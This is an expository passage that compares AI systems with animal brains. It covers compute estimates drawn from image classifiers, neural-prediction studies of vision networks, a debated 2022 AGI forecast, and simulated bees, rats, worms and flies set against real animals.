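The visual cortex is a better sample of the brain than the retina, but its function is harder to describe. Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the right answer about 95% of the time, the same rate as one human tester. The network uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching human speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

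The rest of the estimate is one multiplication and one division:

10¹⁰ FLOP/s × correction for quality ÷ share of the brain doing this job = FLOP/s for the whole brain

The correction is there because the classifier is not really as good as a person. In a 2018 comparison, networks beat people by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary pictures shown for a fifth of a second, but people generally did better when the experimenters altered the pictures. In 2019, another group photographed everyday objects in less predictable ways, and the networks' scores dropped by 40 to 45%. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, and about 5,000 individual faces.

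Carlsmith tries three corrections. He multiplies by 10 to account for the eye's finer detail, since its million output cells carry more than 150,000 numbers do. He multiplies by 100 to allow for a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. For the high estimate, he multiplies by 1,000, a figure he says he pulled "out of thin air".

To estimate what share of the brain does the classifier's task, he first guesses that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. This fits the earlier figures. If vision takes up 27% of the cortex, and the cortex has 19% of the brain's neurons, the visual cortex has about 5% of them. He then assumes that the visual cortex uses between 0.3% and 10% of its capacity for the kind of naming a classifier does. The low figure equals 1% of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

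| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Share of whole brain | Correction | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

These results cover nearly the same range as the mechanistic method, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement means little, because the estimate depends heavily on the share of the brain used for the task, which nobody has measured. With the correction held at 100, the estimate is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if naming objects takes 1% of the brain, but 3 × 10¹⁶, more than 300 times higher, if it takes 0.003%. Measuring the brain by mass instead of by neurons would also change the share, since the visual cortex is about 22% of the brain by mass but 5% by neuron count.

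The choice of program matters just as much. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* begins with a larger classifier, CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image. It treats this program as the equal of the whole of V1, which has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons:

2.6 × 10¹² FLOP × 10 images a second × (86 billion ÷ 280 million) = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

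This estimate falls within Carlsmith's middle range only by luck. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much compute per image as EfficientNet-B2, and the calculation offsets this by treating CoAtNet-7 as equivalent to a much larger share of the brain. With EfficientNet-B2, the same formula gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The author collected most of the numbers before realising that V1 does much more than label still pictures, and concluded that the starting assumption was wrong.

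Similar estimates exist for hearing and language. The estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² FLOP/s when based on a speech recogniser, 10¹³ when based on a translation program and 10¹⁴ when based on a program that locates sounds. Each estimate also relies on a guess that the task takes about 0.1% or 1% of the brain.

### Predicting what neurons do

A program could name objects perfectly and still work nothing like the visual cortex. To check whether the two work similarly, researchers test how well a network's internal values predict recorded brain activity, a method called brain prediction. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* traces the method to neuroscientists at MIT, who showed pictures to monkeys and compared their brain responses with the values inside networks.

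*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes a standard version of the test, which uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The researcher runs the same images through a network and records the values in one of its layers. A simple formula, fitted on 90% of the images, converts those values into predicted brain responses. The score depends on how well the formula predicts responses to the other 10%. The network is trained only to label pictures, and only the formula is fitted to brain data.

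Neurons are noisy, so the same picture produces a somewhat different response each time. Because no model can predict the random part, researchers score a network on the explainable variation, the part that recurs whenever the animal sees the picture.

Carlsmith reports the results that made the method famous. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that the top layer of a network trained to categorise objects predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. A lower layer predicted 51.7% in V4, which comes earlier in the sequence. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that a network trained to classify images predicted 51.6% in V1, while a network trained directly on the V1 recordings predicted only 49.8%.

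Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter that she found the similarity astonishing, because nothing had forced a computer program and a brain to arrive at similar solutions. Yamins and DiCarlo suggested in 2016 that there may be few efficient ways to learn to recognise objects, so evolution and training tend to produce the same ones.

Other experiments suggest that the resemblance is more than an accident of the scoring. Researchers have used networks to design images that make V4 neurons fire more than they naturally do, which would be difficult if the networks had captured nothing about those neurons. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some of its units made it worse at recognising faces but not objects, and disabling others did the reverse. The brain similarly has areas that respond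 especially to faces. When the researchers trained the network on food, it also developed separate units for food. This surprised them because nobody knew of a food area in the visual cortex, but other teams have since found one in people.

Still, "half of the explainable variation" is less than it may sound. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, and in only about half of them did the picture explain more than 15% of the activity. In that half it explained 28% on average. So the share of all the activity that the network accounted for was at least:

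½ of the neurons × 28% × ½ = 7%

The rest was partly noise and partly, perhaps, signals about things other than the picture.

A good prediction may also be easier to get than it looks. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, remarked that noticing one simple thing about a computer can account for half the variation in its transistors. And we can't always infer a unit's role from its responses. Grace Lindsay and her colleagues found units in an image network that responded only to certain objects but contributed nothing to the network's ability to identify things.

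### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Gokce and Schrimpf compared neural recordings with more than 600 networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. The match improved at first and then levelled off, and their fitted curve has a ceiling of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. If better networks were also better models of the brain, one would expect the match to keep improving.

The match to behaviour did not level off. Here the test is whether a network confuses the same objects with one another as primates do, over 240 images. The fitted curve heads towards a perfect score:

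behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ FLOP. The exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Even so, larger networks increasingly made the same mistakes as primates, although their internal workings became no more similar. This fits the thesis in the title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

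Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) made a larger comparison in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, using eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, including brain scans and measurements from outside the skull. More training again helped only up to a point, and very different network designs ended up with similar scores. The best scores were 0.85 for one set of monkey recordings and 0.72 for one set of human brain scans. The average over six sets was 0.53.

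The 2014 score of about 50% and the current score of 85% are not directly comparable. The newer scores are correlations, and a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to only about half of the variation. The recordings also differ.

Some of the shortfall may come from the test rather than the networks. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the conversion formula on more recordings, the scores rose steadily. For four of the sets, the trend pointed to a perfect score given enough data, and for two others to about 0.9 and 0.8. If those projections hold, vision networks contain more of what the visual cortex represents than the present averages suggest. But the projections go well beyond the data anyone has collected, and all eight sets used still pictures, so the results don't show how a network would do on a moving scene.

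The same researchers also trained networks directly on brain recordings. One network's average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks showed the same pattern. These changes are small, but they count against the assumption that a network performs better as it becomes more like a brain.

### An argument from parts to the whole

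One argument from 2022, which goes much further than Carlsmith does, is that AI had already caught up with two large parts of the brain, so human-level AI was probably only about a decade away.

The case for vision rests on CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from 400 million captioned pictures. By about 2015, networks had outperformed people on a standard image-naming test, but they made simple mistakes and did badly on harder tests. CLIP was much more robust. The argument is that CLIP falls somewhere between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a person. According to the argument, naming objects takes up only about 10% of the neurons used for vision, but progress on other visual tasks seems to follow. The argument includes a similar claim about language models and the brain's language areas.

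To explain these matches, the argument proposes that a system's ability depends mainly on the total computation it has used for learning:

total computation = operations per second × seconds of learning

It credits a human brain with the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a human life comes to 10²⁵ operations. An owl monkey's brain has about a hundredth of the capacity and matures in a tenth of the time, and its visual cortex is about a tenth of the whole:

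10²⁵ × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10²¹ operations

Training CLIP took about 10²¹ as well. The brain's language areas come out at 10²⁴, not far above the 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

The argument's last step is that no other part of the brain is likely to be much harder to match. All mammals have the same main brain structures, and the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain. Our ancestors also had too little time to evolve a radically new design. If general learning methods worked for sight and language, they should work for planning and memory too. The remaining gap is in software, because brains still have better learning methods. Researchers will probably close it once brain-sized training runs are cheap enough for many teams to try out ideas. The argument's conclusion is a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

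It does not claim that anyone could get there by combining existing networks, and it expects many brain-sized models to fall short because their training task is too narrow.

The argument named reasoning and long-term coherence as abilities that language models still lacked in 2022, and attributed them to other brain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. Models have since become much better at both, as their performance on the long software tasks described earlier shows. This supports part of the argument, because it is some evidence that general learning methods are not limited to the functions of one or two brain regions.

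The arithmetic is weaker because it depends on a debatable step. The figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second comes from multiplying about 10¹⁴ signals a second by 100, to make a brain's sparse activity comparable with a chip's. Without that factor, a human life comes to only 10²³ operations, and GPT-3 would have overtaken the whole human brain in 2020, which nobody believes. The factor may well be right, but it changes the results a hundredfold, so the agreement between CLIP and the owl monkey is weak evidence. The same rule also puts a program that plays Minecraft close to a cat, which critics dispute.

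The more serious problem is the premise about vision. CLIP is good at matching pictures to words, but the argument offers no evidence that the other 90% of the visual cortex's work will follow. The levelling-off that Gokce and Schrimpf found gives some reason to doubt it, although their finding concerns how networks work, not how well they perform.

### What else the visual cortex does

The vision scientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that saying what a picture shows is a very small part of human vision. She said that vision, at its core, means understanding the world as a three-dimensional space that contains objects and that we can move through. Someone who walks into a kitchen sees how far away the table is, whether the cup is within reach and which way the door is swinging, and may do so without naming any of them.

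These other jobs can take more computation. Carlsmith notes that a network that finds and locates every object in a picture used about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, which only names one. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* adds that the eyes jump about and provide blurred fragments, which the brain has to combine into a steady scene. The brain must also keep track of how things move and of objects that have passed out of sight.

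The functional method works best if each brain region has its own job, because one could then list the jobs and find a program for each. But several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought this picture of the brain was wrong. Even V1, which textbooks describe as a detector of edges and lines, carries signals about other things.

In a 2018 experiment, Stringer and colleagues showed pictures to mice and tracked their spontaneous movements. The movements predicted activity in V1. The neurons that responded to the pictures also carried information about what the mouse was doing, so there was no separate group of neurons for movement.

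Saleem and colleagues had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks at two points. A neuron that responds only to what the mouse sees should respond the same way at both. Many neurons in V1 instead responded differently depending on where the mouse seemed to think it was.

Human V1 also shows evidence of prediction. Chong and colleagues showed people a striped pattern at one angle and then at another, so that it appeared to rotate. Brain scans picked up the angle in between, which had never been on the screen. A simple classifier does not fill in an image it was never shown.

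These findings do not prove that V1 has several functions. When a mouse turns its head, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and V1 may need information about that movement to distinguish a cat's motion from the mouse's own. In that case, V1 would be using the information for vision rather than for a second function. The same could be true of information about the mouse's position, which helps the mouse predict what it is about to see. Primates may also differ from mice.

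But this reply doesn't support the claim that networks have matched the visual cortex. If V1 uses information about movement and place to see, its job is to see for a moving animal, and a program that labels photographs doesn't do that job. And if the same neurons are involved in everything V1 does, counting neurons can't show what share of V1 does the labeling. Carlsmith suggests that the share of signals or energy a task uses might be a rough guide. He is not sure the question makes sense, which was the point of his comparison with a wheelbarrow and a horse's legs.

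### Can the parts be added up?

If someone had a program for each of the brain's jobs, running all of them would take roughly the sum of the computing power each one needs, plus some for the traffic between them. A bad guess about V1 would make the total wrong, perhaps by a large factor, but a rough estimate would still be possible. This is why the functional method can help estimate the hardware needed even though nobody can define the share precisely.

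If a network sees as well as a monkey, we still can't infer whether any network can regulate sleep or learn where food is. Even if separate programs could do each of these things, they would need to be connected to match a whole brain.

AI's success with vision and language is weak evidence that it will match the other parts of the brain, because these successes are not a random sample. Photographs come with labels and every word in a text is followed by another word, so it is easy to collect millions of examples with the right answer attached. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for the hypothalamus, where the right response depends on the state of the body and its effects may show up only much later. Carlsmith raises the same worry about models of neurons. If scientists have left some circuits unmodelled because they are more complicated, success with the simpler ones is a poor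 guide to the rest.

He also offers a more hopeful explanation. Scientists may have done better with the senses and muscles simply because inputs and outputs are easier to measure there than in the depths of the cortex. The remaining circuits would then be harder to study but no harder to imitate. The progress in reasoning since 2022 fits this explanation better, but reasoning problems in mathematics and software also have answers that a computer can check. No one has properly tested either explanation on the parts of the brain that keep an animal alive.

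The strictest test of whether a program matches a brain region would be to replace the region with the program and see whether the animal behaves as before. The retina is the obvious place to try, but in 2020 Carlsmith quoted the view of Stanford's artificial retina project that no blind patient would give up a cane or a guide dog for the implants then available. The people he consulted attributed this to the difficulty of connecting a device to the right fibres of the optic nerve, rather than to a lack of computing power or of knowledge about what the retina does. V1 would be far harder to replace because it exchanges signals with many other regions, and a substitute would have to interpret everything they send it, including information about the animal's location and movement.

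## Has any artificial system reproduced what a whole animal does?

No artificial system does everything that even a simple animal does. A small network can sort pictures about as well as a honeybee, a simulated rat can gallop and follow a scent, and a program built from a map of a fly's brain can make a simulated body walk. Each reproduces only a small part of what the animal does. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, the best-known simulations reproduce little more than its crawling.

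### A separate test for each animal

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) proposes an equivalent for animals, the "embodied Turing test", which compares how a machine and an animal deal with the physical world. The test varies by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Yann LeCun is one of the paper's 27 authors, so the proposal gives some idea of what sceptics want to see before they agree that a machine matches a rat.

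Besides their special skills, nearly all animals share some basic abilities. They move around for a purpose, combine what they see with what they smell, tell food from threats, find their way back to places they have been, weigh a possible meal against the danger of getting it, and cope with new situations. Zador and colleagues would therefore test whether a machine keeps learning, applies what it has learned to new tasks, and remembers it for life. They suggest starting with artificial worms and moving up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, using simulated animals first and robots later.

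The proposed test has no passing threshold, because nobody has said how many of a beaver's habits an artificial beaver needs. In Turing's test, by contrast, the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. The proposed test is still useful here because it requires the animal's abilities together in one body and gives learning as much weight as movement.

Zador and colleagues also want machines to be as energy-efficient as brains. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. Energy efficiency is a sensible goal for engineers, but it doesn't belong in a test of behaviour, because a machine that built dams as well as a beaver would match the beaver's dam-building however much electricity it used.

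### Sorting pictures like a honeybee

Cotra's forecast relied partly on the claim that vision networks do about as well as bees while using about as much computing. Eleni Shor, who posted on the forum LessWrong as guicost, checked the claim by finding a task on which both bees and networks had been tested. The task is to sort pictures into categories after seeing only one or a few examples of each.

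The bees' results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze, flew past a sample picture, and then looked through a transparent wall at four other pictures, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. For the first three days, or about 80 rewarded visits per bee, the match was an exact copy of the sample. The experimenters then changed the match to a different picture of the same kind of thing: another landscape, another plant stem, or another flower of the same shape.

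The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though nobody had trained them to use categories. They did no better when they only had to find an exact copy. Shor suspects that eyesight limited their accuracy in both cases, because from that distance a bee sees each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

Shor compared the bees with a network that Lee and colleagues built in 2019. The network is given one small photograph from each of five categories and then sorts a new photograph into one of them. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shor estimates that the bees' 60% with four choices is equivalent to about 55% with five, so the network did better. But the bees probably had harder pictures, since two of their four categories were similar-looking flowers. Shor also picked the weakest of the available networks because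 it was closest to the bees. The best ones scored about 90%.

The next step was to compare the computing. A similar but larger network needs 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee's network has 12 layers instead of 18 and takes pictures of 32 by 32 pixels:

5 × 10⁸ × 12/18 × (32/112)² = 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture

Shor gives 2 × 10⁷, apparently because of a slip in the picture size, but the difference is too small to matter. For the bee, Shor used Carlsmith's mechanistic method, with a million neurons and a billion synapses. Signals at the synapses come to about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and working out when each neuron fires adds about 10¹⁰. Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, which take up about a third of the brain. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a bee took to choose, so Shor assumed five seconds:

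1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 1/3 × 5 seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture

On these figures, the bee uses about 1,000 times as much computation as the network for a slightly worse result.

Rohin Shah, in a reply to the post, objected that a network trained for one task should need less computation than an animal that evolved to do many. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance. They could probably cope with a wider range of images, such as drawings, though another reader was less sure. A bee might also recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time.

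Shor ultimately wanted to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. If networks are 1,000 times as efficient as bees, the simplest guess is that such an AI would need a thousandth of the computing a human brain does. Shah thought a transformative AI would need much more general understanding than an image classifier does, and roughly guessed that the factor should be about 20 instead of 1,000. He did not offer a corrected figure for the bee.

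The bee's figure depends on how much of its brain is counted, though. If sorting takes up 0.3% to 10% of the mushroom bodies, the same share of the visual cortex that Carlsmith allowed for naming objects, the bee uses between 6 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per picture, which is only 3 to 100 times Shor's figure for the network. Most of the network's apparent advantage may come from counting everything else the bee's brain was doing at the time.

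Shor acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to bees and thought bees' ability to learn from few examples was more impressive than the networks'. Bees can learn to recognise particular human faces and to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso, usually from fewer than ten examples. Another reader suggested a better question: how much of a bee's behaviour could someone reproduce by combining many programs in a drone? Nobody in the discussion tried to answer it, and the picture-sorting network helps very little because it can't fly or look for flowers.

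### A rat in a physics simulator

Researchers have come closest to reproducing a whole mammal with the rat. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a rat's body in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. They based its proportions on laboratory rats and gave it 38 separately controllable movements. It had a small colour camera on its head, touch sensors on its paws, and sensors for the position of its joints and which way was up. It had no hearing, smell or whiskers.

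One network learned to control this body in four tasks: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting blue balls in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network was not given the task's identity and had to infer it from the camera images. The bowl task was harder to learn than the others. The researchers first trained a specialist network on it, then used that network to guide the general one.

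The virtual rat reared, ran, climbed and jumped. When it galloped, it took strides at the same rate as a real rat, although nobody had trained it to copy one. In other respects, it moved unlike a rat, because rewarding a network for crossing a gap does not train it to cross the way an animal would.

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, fixed this by having the network imitate real animals. They filmed rats in a circular arena for 607 hours with six cameras and tracked 23 points on each rat's body. For training, they picked 847 five-second clips of walking, rearing, grooming and other behaviour. At every step, the network receives the positions the real rat's body will take over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds and calculates how hard to turn each joint to reach them. The trained network could also follow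 movements that were not in its training clips.

The rats had electrodes in either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum (part of the basal ganglia), two brain regions that help control movement. The researchers could therefore test how well the network predicted brain activity, as in the vision studies. For most of the neurons they could compare, the network's internal values predicted firing better than any measurement of the rat's movements did, including joint angles, speeds and forces. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues later reported in *Author Correction* (2025) that a software bug had made them leave out many usable neurons. With the bug fixed, the comparison covered 1,788 neurons in the striatum and 1,095 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change.

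Networks that imitated the rats better also had internal activity more like the rats' brain activity. In vision, the match with the brain stopped improving as networks got better at their task, so performance and brain-like activity may be more closely linked in movement. When Aldarondo and colleagues changed the simulated body's weight or made its head heavier relative to the rest, the network often became worse at imitating the rats and predicting their neural activity.

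But a recording of a real rat determines where this virtual rat goes, when it stops to groom and how long it sits still. The network turns an intended movement into forces at the joints, which is a hard problem and an important part of what a brain does. It leaves out everything that led the real rat to make that movement, such as hunger, curiosity, or a noise outside the arena.

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion*, published in October 2026, goes some way towards removing the need for a recording. It describes SCAMPER, a system that first learns to imitate an hour of real rat movement and then compresses what it has learned into a set of movement commands. One part of the system continues whatever the rat is doing. Another switches between behaviours at random, in roughly the pattern that real rats show. When the researchers set a task, a further network learns by trial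 and error to steer the body and to choose when to pursue the goal and when to wander.

SCAMPER's training recordings contained no trotting or galloping, but both gaits appeared when the researchers rewarded higher speeds. Across 18 measurements of gait, the virtual rat's walk differed from that of real rats by 0.6 standard deviations on average, and its gallop by 1.9. For a network that had learned without imitating rats, the differences were 3.4 and 5.9. SCAMPER also learned to rear up and hold its head at a target height, and to find treats by scent in an arena. When the treats were far from the starting point, only the full system learned to find them, because only it wandered far enough to come across any.

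The simulated rat still does far less than a real one. The hour of training data contained only walking, rearing, sitting still and grooming. The researchers describe their rat as effectively "blind and deaf", and its sense of smell is simplified because the simulator supplies the direction in which the scent gets stronger. Motors turn its joints instead of muscles. The researchers also trained a separate steering network for each running speed, whereas a real rat uses one brain at every speed. The work does not cover sleeping, fleeing from a predator, fighting, mating or raising young.

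Other projects have added missing pieces one at a time. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* put the same simulated body into mazes with moving goals, detours and shortcuts. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine brains with bodies, describes a simulated mouse foreleg with 50 muscles. *Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) argues that most digital animals cover nerves, anatomy or mechanics separately, and proposes a mouse that would combine them, with muscles, tendons and a sense of touch. This mouse is still a proposal, and someone would have to connect the existing pieces to build it.

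### Worms and flies built from their wiring

Unlike the virtual rat's network, a brain emulation is a simulation built from the measured cells and connections of a particular nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a strict standard for the term, under which an emulation should behave as the animal does because the same processes occur inside it. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the person's brain would either have the memory or lack it.

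The worm C. elegans is the obvious animal to start with, because biologists have repeatedly mapped the connections between its neurons. It crawls, reverses, pauses, follows chemicals towards food and finds the temperature it prefers. When food disappears, it searches nearby with sharp turns before going farther away. It also sleeps, and it learns to avoid smells that it associates with harm. Males sometimes leave food to look for mates.

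OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons, muscles and body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it can produce basic crawling, but following chemicals, responding to temperature and learning are still goals. Its simulated neurons drive the body but receive no signals back, though the project is working on adding them. A newer model, BAAIWorm, connects the nervous system, body and surroundings in a loop, and reproduces some simple sensory responses and the worm's zigzag path. This is real progress since Carlsmith wrote in 2020, but it still falls far short of everything listed in the previous paragraph.

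Reproducing the worm's behaviour is hard even though it has only about 300 neurons, because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but gives little information about how strongly they affect one another or how each one responds. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what the map suggested. Some spread outside the synapses, through chemical messengers. Biologists have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells and channels, so OpenWorm's builders had to borrow values from other animals.

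Another approach is to train a network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without modelling the biology. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The network has no body and produces no behaviour.

Fruit flies have about 140,000 neurons in the brain, and complete maps of their wiring became available only in the 2020s. By 2025, models based on the adult map could predict which circuits are involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected such a model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's figures of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026),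 but it can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing the strength of its connections. This is a large omission because real flies learn, and adding more neurons to the model would not fix it.

Eon Systems describes its virtual fly more cautiously than the headlines do. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain would control a virtual body.

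A brain map alone doesn't show how signals get from the brain to the legs, so it is hard to tell how much of a simulated fly's walking comes from the fly's wiring. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that earlier maps left out how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. A map published in June 2026 includes these links and suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour. Anyone working from an earlier map had to supply the missing connections, and these additions may produce some of the walking that people attribute to the fly's wiring. To check, researchers could replace the fly's wiring with another animal's. If the body walked just as well, the fly's wiring would not explain the walking.

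Several studies have relied more heavily on the fly's wiring to produce behaviour. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) built that wiring into the network that controls a simulated body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and obtained responses to sensory input without any training. That is better evidence that the wiring itself matters, because training could not have produced the behaviour. *The cyborg fly* (2026) found that reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body, but coordination needs stand-ins. A reflex needs only a short path from a sense organ to a muscle, while walking across uneven ground requires six legs to keep time with one another and adjust to what each foot touches.

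The release of a new map of the male fly's nervous system in September 2026 led hobbyists to post videos of virtual flies playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these flies worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of those whose source code he could find did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it had learned a single track and barely used what it saw. Mineault still liked the videos as a way to interest the public in neuroscience.

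Emulation of a mammal is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Simulations of young zebrafish, which have simpler brains than mice, reproduce one reflex, swimming to keep up with moving scenery. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain the slow progress.

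### Is a Minecraft player as capable as a cat?

In 2022, OpenAI built VPT, the Minecraft program described as close to a cat in the argument from parts to the whole. It learned to play the game, which involves gathering materials and building things, by copying videos of people playing. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make diamond tools, which requires a long series of steps in the right order.

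The argument originally included the claim that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. A critic who helped run a Minecraft contest for AI systems disagreed, and also rated VPT well below a cat. The argument's defender withdrew the claim about expert humans and kept only the one about diamond tools.

The case for VPT uses a thought experiment in which VPT and a cat's brain swap jobs. If a cat's brain were wired into Minecraft so that the cat could look around and move in the game just by intending to, rewards would probably never teach it to make diamond tools. On this view, VPT's method could probably learn to play a realistic game about being a cat well, given thousands of hours of video from cats' eyes, because a cat's day consists mostly of navigation, ambush and hunting, with few puzzles. The network wouldn't need to control every muscle, because a cat's brainstem already supplies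 walking and jumping. The cortex only has to call on them, much as a player presses a key to make a character jump.

The critic doubted that VPT would do well in the cat game unless the game was much simpler than the real world. Most simulations are easier than real life because they are far less varied. The defender answered that many housecats see little more than the inside of one house. The critic also suspected that VPT had memorised the most common strategies in its videos and was not especially good at planning. The defender partly agreed but pointed out that people also learn much of Minecraft from videos.

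Another reader sided with the cat and argued that a patient trainer can teach some cats to recognise commands and perform tricks, while it is hard to say what it would mean for VPT to do that. VPT's defender accepted that a cat's brain is more general and learns more efficiently, but maintained that VPT might be more capable in the ways that matter for building general AI.

After that concession, the two sides agreed about most of the facts. The defender thought there was only about a 20% chance that anyone would win the contest's top prize that year, and the critic found this reasonable. They disagreed about whether a cat's range should count for more than VPT's skill at one long task. Range has to count when the question is whether a system does what a whole animal does. VPT does none of the jobs a cat's brain does, and the claim that its method could learn them depends on a game that nobody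 had built.

A fairer comparison would give animals and machines the same tasks. Animal-AI, first released in 2019, is a simulated arena in which an agent looks for food. Its tasks copy animal experiments, such as detouring around a transparent barrier or remembering the location of food that has gone out of sight. When children aged six to ten later tried some of these tasks, they did about as well as the best programs from the first Animal-AI competition at simple navigation, and clearly better at detours and hidden food. In 2024 researchers connected several general-purpose language models to the arena. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children still outperformed them. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to how today's models would perform. The children's scores are also only a substitute for animal scores, since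 rats have not been tested in the simulated arena.

### How close each system comes

The embodied Turing test gives us a way to compare these systems, although each was built for a different purpose.

| System | Animal | What it reproduces | Where its behaviour comes from | Some of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' network | Bee | Sorting pictures from one example each | Training on photographs | Flight, finding flowers, returning home |
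| Virtual rodent (2019) | Rat | Running, jumping, searching a maze, timed touches | Trial and error | Smell, hearing, whiskers, natural movement |
| Virtual rodent (2024) | Rat | Walking, rearing, grooming | Imitating recordings | Choosing what to do |
| SCAMPER (2026) | Rat | Natural gaits, rearing, finding treats | Imitation, then trial and error | Sight, hearing, muscles, other rats |
| OpenWorm and BAAIWorm | Worm | Crawling, some responses to the senses | Mapped wiring, with many values estimated | Most of its search for food, learning, sleep |
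| Eon's fly (2026) | Fly | Walking, turning, grooming | Mapped wiring | Memory and learning |
| VPT (2022) | Cat | Nothing that a cat does | Copying players, then trial and error | The cat's whole repertoire |

SCAMPER comes closest to what Zador and colleagues asked for, because it moves like the animal, pursues a goal and decides for itself when to explore. The fly and worm models do less, but there is a stronger case that they work the way the animal does. No system yet does well at both behaving like an animal and working like one. The 2024 virtual rat is a partial exception, since its network predicted activity in two regions of a real rat's brain, but neither its imitation of the rat nor that prediction covers what the rest of the brain was doing.

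All the animals in the table learn throughout their lives, and this is where the machines fall furthest short. The picture-sorting network can learn a new category from one example, but a bee can do this while also remembering where its hive is. SCAMPER can learn a new task only when researchers train it again. Even the worm, which Zador and colleagues proposed as the first and easiest step, learns to avoid a smell after a bad experience, but the leading simulation of the worm does not.

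## Do machines understand the physical world less well than a rat?

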